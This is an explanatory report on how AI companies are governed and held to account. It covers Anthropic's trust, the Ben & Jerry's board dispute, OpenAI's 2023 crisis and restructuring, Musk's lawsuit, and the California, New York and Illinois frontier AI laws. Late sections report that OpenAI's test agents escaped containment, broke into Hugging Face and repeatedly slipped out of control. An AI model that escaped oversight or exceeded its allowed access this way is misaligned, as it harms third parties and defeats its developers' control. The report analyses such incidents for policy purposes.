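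Serving trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a board committee. Terms last a year and trustees can renew them indefinitely. Turnover has been quick. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust, but Cuéllar was not among the four trustees reported in late October. They were Neil Shah, a global health expert, as chair; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth place was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees are serious people with reputations to protect, but those without a background in AI safety may depend heavily on the company's own staff to judge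 technical risks.

### The power to end the trust

The trust's designers also gave stockholders a way around it. Morley and colleagues listed several ways to change the arrangement. Most need the trustees' consent, but one lets a supermajority of stockholders act alone. The size of that supermajority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The lawyers called this power a failsafe, though critics call it a kill switch.

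The exact terms for overriding the trust are hard to establish from public documents. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated note on an earlier charter, lists 85% of the voting power as one threshold that applied from November 2025. In the autumn 2026 charter, loops found no override and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz, who read the October prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

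These details determine whom the switch protects. It was meant to protect investors from the trustees, but its use may now depend mainly on the people who run the company. If an 85% threshold applied to the general vote as it has stood since the offering, public investors could not end the trust without the founders, because everyone else's votes add up to 49.9%. The founders could end it with the support of about 70% of the other votes. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, but their shares carry no general vote.

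The public cannot enforce the trust in court, just as it cannot enforce the benefit-corporation statute. The arrangement is a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of named beneficiaries, so there is no beneficiary to complain that the trustees neglected their job. Under the trust agreement as of 2023, Anthropic could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company's equity for long enough.

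### The designers' case

Morley and colleagues were defending a client, but their argument is worth considering. Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that the laws restraining other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI companies. They also believed that a company could lead on safety only if it led commercially, which required investors. A structure that deterred investors would leave a well-governed company with no influence over the technology.

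Many of the trust's features follow from this. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their peers review them regularly, and they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees, which keeps the trust connected to the business. The failsafe reassures investors that a few unelected people cannot wipe out their investment. The lawyers called the arrangement a "modest experiment" and included ways to amend it.

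The arrangement plainly worked as a way to raise money. Zinner puts Anthropic's proceeds from the offering and a concurrent private sale at about $117 billion after expenses. That sum is weaker evidence that the trust works as a safeguard. If safety and profit go together, as the founders believed they would, an ordinary board has little reason to neglect safety. The trust is needed only when the two conflict, and that is when the concessions to investors weaken it.

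### Guardians who answer to nobody

The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) make the most detailed case against such arrangements in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They study what they call mission guardians, trustees or directors whom investors do not appoint but who can put a company's mission above investors' wishes. Normal directors answer to the stockholders, who can vote for someone else, whereas Fried and Reiter describe guardians as "agents without principals".

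The usual worry is that guardians will do too little. The company needs capital, its founders want to build, and its employees own shares that rise with its profits. Guardians meet these people constantly and rarely meet the public they are supposed to protect. Paying guardians for results can't fix this, because no one has a measure of "benefit to humanity" on which to base a bonus.

Fried and Reiter accept all of this but add that people who answer to nobody may also do too much, pursuing their own reading of a vague mission at great cost to investors and without achieving it. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble". Their two examples are the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and an ice-cream company, which they discuss at much greater length.

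### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it with a social mission that included paying livable wages and opposing growth hormones in milk. By 1999 its stock had fallen almost 50% from its peak. Unilever, a consumer-goods multinational, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to secure the deal.

Unilever could fill two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine went to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only by one another. They were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides mostly settled their disagreements in private. According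 to the board, for example, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. The independent directors wanted to end sales in those territories. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, they had the company announce that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. But Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so ending sales in the territories meant ending them in Israel too. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line to the announcement promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that this was not their position.

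The backlash fell mainly on Unilever. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone had held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently giving Zinger the rights to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to stop those sales thus ended with the licensee owning the rights.

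The directors sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million over two years for human rights and humanitarian groups. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement. By then Unilever had announced that it would spin off its ice-cream brands, which became a separate listed business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, which left only the company's two appointees. The former directors went to court to challenge the changes, and the case was still open when Fried and Reiter published in May 2026.

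### How much one ice-cream company can prove

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with the investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose controlling foundation and trust have missions that fit well with profit. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave two failures and one undecided case, too few to estimate how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail. Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

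It is also uncertain whether the boycott caused all of the harm to investors. Fried and Reiter point to the chief executive's departure and a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value around the time of the announcement, but they acknowledge that Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time. The headline of the article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices, and their source on the chief executive's exit links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are much easier to trace to the boycott.

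The case is better evidence about vague missions. The company's articles described its social mission as "nonpartisan", and Fried and Reiter argue convincingly that a boycott of this kind went beyond its historical concerns. Anthropic's mission is even vaguer. A trustee could sincerely believe that it requires the company to pause training, or to race to build powerful AI before a less careful rival does.

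Ben & Jerry's also divided control in a way that Anthropic does not. The independent directors could start a dispute by objecting to a licence, but they had too little power to win it because the chief executive and the staff worked for Unilever. Directors elected by Anthropic's trust sit on the board that runs the whole company, so if they filled all four seats and agreed, they could hold back a model without needing anyone else to carry out a boycott for them.

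Events after 2021 support the older worry at least as well as the new one. Unilever got round the licence decision within a year, and a successor company emptied the board within five. The guardians extracted money for causes they favoured but lost on the issue they had fought over. An investor might conclude that guardians are dangerous, but someone deciding whether to trust a company's promise should notice that the owner got past directors it had no power to dismiss.

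### Fewer reckless guardians, or weaker ones

Anthropic's kill switch responds to the investors' fear. In a shorter summary of their paper, Fried and Reiter expect it to deter trustees from doing too much and to let investors remove them if deterrence fails. They also accept that it makes trustees more likely to do too little.

The two effects come from the same mechanism. Suppose the trust's directors are considering whether to withhold a model that would earn billions. They must decide whether the danger justifies the loss, and because of the switch they must also consider whether holding out would provoke enough stockholders to abolish the trust. They may give way to preserve their influence for a later and more serious case. The switch can have this effect even if stockholders never use it. A high threshold reduces the pressure, which is one reason the unpublished details matter so much.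 Requiring the founders' agreement also reduces it, but makes the trust's independence depend on the founders.

A better threshold would not solve the problem of competition. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two firms are unlikely to do society much good, because "unguarded" firms will rush to take the profitable opportunities that guarded ones give up. Mowshowitz finds a similar point in Anthropic's prospectus, which he reads as saying that the company will not slow frontier AI development by itself and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research.

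The argument is weaker for some risks than for others. A company that keeps an unreliable model away from its own computer systems prevents accidents there, whatever its competitors do. One firm's restraint could also set an example. But Fried and Reiter doubt that many companies will choose guardians after the troubles at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. They expect those that do to install a kill switch. Their list of three companies does not include Google, Meta or xAI, which signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI.

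## Checking a charity's duties: OpenAI from the 2023 board dispute to Musk's lawsuit

No one outside Anthropic and its investors can sue to enforce its trust. OpenAI, however, began as a charity in 2015, and its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. State officials police charities, so OpenAI's mission has a public enforcer, unlike that of an ordinary benefit corporation.

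### What a charity's directors owe

A charity has no stockholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose and the people it exists to serve, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its stockholders. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) agreed with OpenAI's nonprofit restates that the nonprofit's directors must further its mission and act with loyalty and care, as defined by the law of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. Loyalty means putting the charity's purpose ahead of their own interests, and care means informing themselves adequately before they decide.

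As with Anthropic, letting every beneficiary sue would be unworkable, so states leave enforcement mainly to their attorneys general. According to Delaware News, Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means everyone. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. A charity's own directors can usually sue too, and a donor sometimes can if the gift came with conditions.

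Everyone else has to ask an official to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), arguing that OpenAI had let charitable assets go to private profit. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Bonta that many of the petition's legal arguments collapsed "under a fair account of the facts". The petitioners had no right to a ruling on the dispute.

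An attorney general also has other interests to weigh. The memorandum's opening paragraphs credit OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for California's economy. Bonta's announcement of the deal, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he won, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

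### Which of OpenAI's promises had legal force

OpenAI made its founding promises in several documents, of which the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation is the most binding because it defines the purpose the directors must serve. Under the 2015 version, the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". The mission later became ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. An attorney general can enforce a certificate, but this wording gives directors wide discretion, including over when open-sourcing is "applicable".

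The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is more specific. It is a published statement of principles, not a corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that this promise would legally bind the for-profit company only if it were in the company's certificate, which it is not. The two states did require the company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, so an official could cite it in a dispute. But a court would first have to decide how much a duty to follow "principles" requires.

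Other promises depended on OpenAI's structure and contracts. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, capped its investors' profits and gave the nonprofit full control of its management. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. These terms had legal force, but the parties could renegotiate them. By the end of the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit had lost its right to profits above the cap, and Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI.

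### November 2023: a dismissal that lasted five days

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need the investors' consent. Fried and Reiter write that the directors risked wiping out the investors, apparently in part because they thought the safety mission required it.

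Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many employees owned a stake in the business and had been about to sell shares at a high valuation. Investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report that Not For Private Gain cites, but did not need to because Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

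There was little doubt that the board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it lacked the practical power to make its decision last, because it could not make engineers work for a new chief executive. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same technology at a company with no charitable mission. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore have concluded that reinstating Altman served it better than standing firm. The duty of loyalty required directors to pursue the mission but gave them no means of withstanding a walkout.

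The board also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information may be slow to discover that he is withholding it.

### Was the structure at fault, or the board?

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departing director, had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure could be a model for others. In The Economist in May 2024, they concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, and that governments should start building effective regulation.

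Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine and blamed their predecessors. They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose findings OpenAI had summarized publicly in March 2024. The review found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or warning to important stakeholders. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

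The criticism of the board's conduct is persuasive. The directors asked hundreds of people to accept the loss of a popular leader and gave them almost no reasons. The decision might have survived if they had documented their case and shared it early with senior staff and Microsoft. But the new board commissioned the review, and outsiders have seen only the summary. The criticism also does not answer much of Toner and McCauley's argument, because employees who owned shares and an investor that supplied the computing power would have had the same interests whatever the board said. If such a structure works only when part-time directors handle a corporate crisis nearly perfectly, outsiders should not rely on it heavily.

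Fried and Reiter make their charge of "double trouble" partly because several of the most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI. It is hard to know how many would have left anyway.

### What two states obtained in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the business from the charity. A benefit corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would do philanthropy in fields such as health and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

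This is the best evidence that charity law can constrain an AI company. The two officials changed the plan of one of the world's most valuable startups without filing a lawsuit. However, they had unusually strong leverage because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction they could object to, and they had less leverage once it closed.

The table below sets out the main terms, drawn from the California memorandum and from Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's certificate.

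| Subject | What the terms provide | Where they stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing directors | Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
| Separate boards | The safety committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and a second director had to do so within a year | Everyone else may sit on both boards |
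| Safety | The committee has an effective right of approval over safety matters and can halt a release | A 2024 resolution that describes its powers is not public |
| Major changes | The nonprofit must approve a new mission or a sale of the company; California gets 21 days' notice of these and of any weakening of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors | California can object, but has no veto under the memorandum |
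| Information | The company reports publicly each year; its senior staff are available to meet California's officials quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year | There is no list of safety incidents that OpenAI must report |

The overlap between the boards matters most. A nonprofit director who thinks the company is neglecting safety can vote to replace the company's directors, but nearly all of them also sit on the nonprofit's board. They must attend annual training on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide it.

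The nonprofit's finances also give it a reason to favour speed. At the restructuring it received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth some $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Not For Private Gain coalition worries that this incentive could bias the safety committee towards release, but it still called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal.

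Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But the 2023 board did try, and its failure suggests that control is weak when staff and investors unite against the board.

The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. California could ask a court to order compliance. It could also revisit its decision not to object if OpenAI had supplied false information or left out material facts, because the decision relied on what OpenAI had told the state. Both states also keep their ordinary powers over charities. Not For Private Gain explains that they could, in principle, intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. That would be difficult to prove, since the committee could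 say it had judged the model safe. The coalition therefore wants the states to require the committee to record its reasoning in writing at the time of each decision.

### What the states did with their powers in 2026

OpenAI met the deadline for a second separate director about six weeks early, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written for the agreement's first anniversary, points out that this left nine of the 11 directors on both boards, including two finance executives appointed in July. It credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement but not the intent.

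Some of the review's other complaints go beyond what the memorandum requires. The review says the nonprofit must properly staff its safety committee. The memorandum does not require this, though it gives the nonprofit a right to reasonable staff and resources from the company. The review also objects that OpenAI dropped references to safety from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission as worded in the certificate, so rewording it elsewhere, such as in a tax filing, would not change the directors' legal duties.

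Charity law covers self-dealing, in which directors use their position to benefit themselves. In May the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, as Russell reported for The Sacramento Bee. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and lists Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as holders of Cerebras shares. A charity regulator would normally want to examine such a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that the price was unfair. The Economic Security Project, whose California arm belongs to the coalition, also published a request that Bonta have the nonprofit's assets valued independently before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

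The states took their most visible action after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware also served a subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

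Two weeks later California sued OpenAI, but it has yet to prove its case. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

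The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law. That choice is understandable, because to win on charity law the state would probably have to show that particular directors had been disloyal or careless. Under the laws it cites, the state can focus on what the company did and told the public, and can seek civil penalties. But California could bring such claims against a developer that had never been a charity, and Barmann notes that Florida's attorney general had filed a similar suit against OpenAI in June. The defendants in the California case include the Foundation, which is supposed to protect the mission.

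The complaint also gives reason to doubt that the agreement keeps the state informed. OpenAI had promised to give California's officials timely information about its operations in connection with their regular meetings. A year later, the state alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the meetings did not give the state what it needed after a serious incident.

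### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises as a private citizen. He had helped to start the organisation, given it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court. He claimed they had unjustly enriched themselves and breached a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use his donations for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

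The states' agreements with OpenAI did not end Musk's suit, because the California memorandum binds only its parties. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal.

Musk wanted remedies that an attorney general might have sought. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the defendants could have had to pay OpenAI's own nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit business.

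The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years, and Musk filed on 5 August 2024, so the cutoff was 5 August 2021. OpenAI argued that the three-year period had started well before then, because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on profits. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case early, because the timing was a disputed question of fact for the jury.

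The jury therefore heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's whole history before deciding whether Musk had sued in time. Toner and McCauley testified about dismissing Altman (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about an old journal entry in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

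On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said substantial evidence supported the verdict and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

The question of timing came first on the verdict form, and The Decoder (2026) confirmed from the form that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether building a huge business around the charity would have broken such a trust. OpenAI's lawyers said the gifts had not created one because they came without conditions.

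Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", but the jury had ruled only on whether he sued in time. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, though no court has found that they did. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge suggested an appeal could be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

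Few other people could have brought this case. Musk's claim rested on his donations, so a member of the public with the same evidence could not have made it. He could also afford a three-week trial and an expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his gifts. His closeness to the founders gave him a claim but made it harder to argue that he hadn't known what they were doing. Because he had founded a competitor, xAI, OpenAI could present the suit as sabotage. A donor with no commercial motive might have drawn more sympathy, but would have had less reason to spend so much.

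Although Musk lost, his suit made public some evidence that the public enforcers, and the people petitioning them, might not otherwise have had. *OpenAI Report Card* relies on material from the case for its account of Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI, and EyesOnOpenAI cited evidence from the trial when it asked Bonta to revisit his agreement.

The attorney general would have had more time to sue than Musk. California law generally allows the state ten years to bring an action to enforce a charitable trust, so a claim about the 2019 subsidiary would still have been timely in 2024. Bonta chose to negotiate instead. In the memorandum, he agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, but he reserved his other rights. He could still ask a court to decide whether OpenAI's directors have served its mission,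 though his November complaint concerns whether OpenAI endangered and misled the public.

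## Checking laws that hold a company to its own safety plan

OpenAI's directors owe charitable duties only because its founders set it up as a nonprofit. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to every company that trains AI models on a large enough scale, whatever its legal form. Each developer writes its own safety framework, but the statute legally requires it to follow that framework.

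SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach of "trust but verify". SB 53 was meant to carry out the report's recommendations, and a California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025), the new bill left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. The final version also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general make rules, and instead has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying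 by the technology industry had weakened the law.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

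A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models used only internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

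Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

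A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will learn of them only through a yearly summary, starting in 2027, that combines the reports and omits identifying details.

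Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that ignores its framework for a year has committed one violation or hundreds.

Among private individuals, SB 53 gives only employees a right to sue. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can also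 recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

These protections are strong, but few people qualify for them. They cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that a colleague had hidden a test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. SB 53's protections also do not cover reports to journalists.

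### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 defines a catastrophe but sets no limit on how likely one may be before a developer has to act. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model with more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, while its rival sets the limit at 1 in 100. The rival accepts 100 times as much risk, yet both companies comply if they publish their limits and keep to them. Another company could avoid numbers and promise to release a model only when its executives judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. It would be very hard to prove that the company had broken such a promise.

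The company also chooses the tests and decides whether a model has failed them. The statute requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but not to give them access. OpenAI's statement that it "may" seek outside input arguably satisfies the requirement to describe an approach.

SB 53 also gives no official the job of checking whether companies follow their plans. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a company or run its own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general can investigate a suspected breach, as California's subpoena to OpenAI shows, but only with some reason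 to suspect one.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Two other states have adopted versions of the law. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

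The table compares the three laws. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois column draws on a late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with starting dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and penalties from a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft.

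| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred |
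| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
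| Employee protection | A section of its own | No section of its own | A section of its own, from 2027 |

New York's main addition is an office with the power to make rules. Large developers pay for the office, so its budget depends less on the legislature than an ordinary agency's does. New York also requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. The office may be able to use its rules to insist on that detail.

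A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day. The filing works like a business registration rather than a drug approval, because the office does not judge whether the model is safe.

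The Illinois audit addresses the lack of checking in California. Under the bill, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company will examine each year whether it has complied, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor largely measures the company against its own plan, as under the White House accord, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

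Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard, since the large developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The deadlines and procedures vary, but New York and Illinois copied California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so all three laws would miss any important kind of incident that those definitions leave out.

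Congress could also override these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on developing AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by December 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is close to what Wiener's bills were meant to address, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

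The definition of a critical safety incident makes that answer understandable. Two of its four parts, on unauthorised access to model weights and on loss of control, apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but no injuries have been reported. Another part covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A cyberattack without human supervision is the kind of conduct this part covers, but the harm reported here is far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

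The remaining part is easier to argue about because it doesn't require any harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that agents capable of this break-in had shown such an increase. OpenAI could reply that evading a control is not the same as deceiving the people who run it, or that one intrusion is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether the attack was reportable. The text allows that reading, which is more cautious than the state's.

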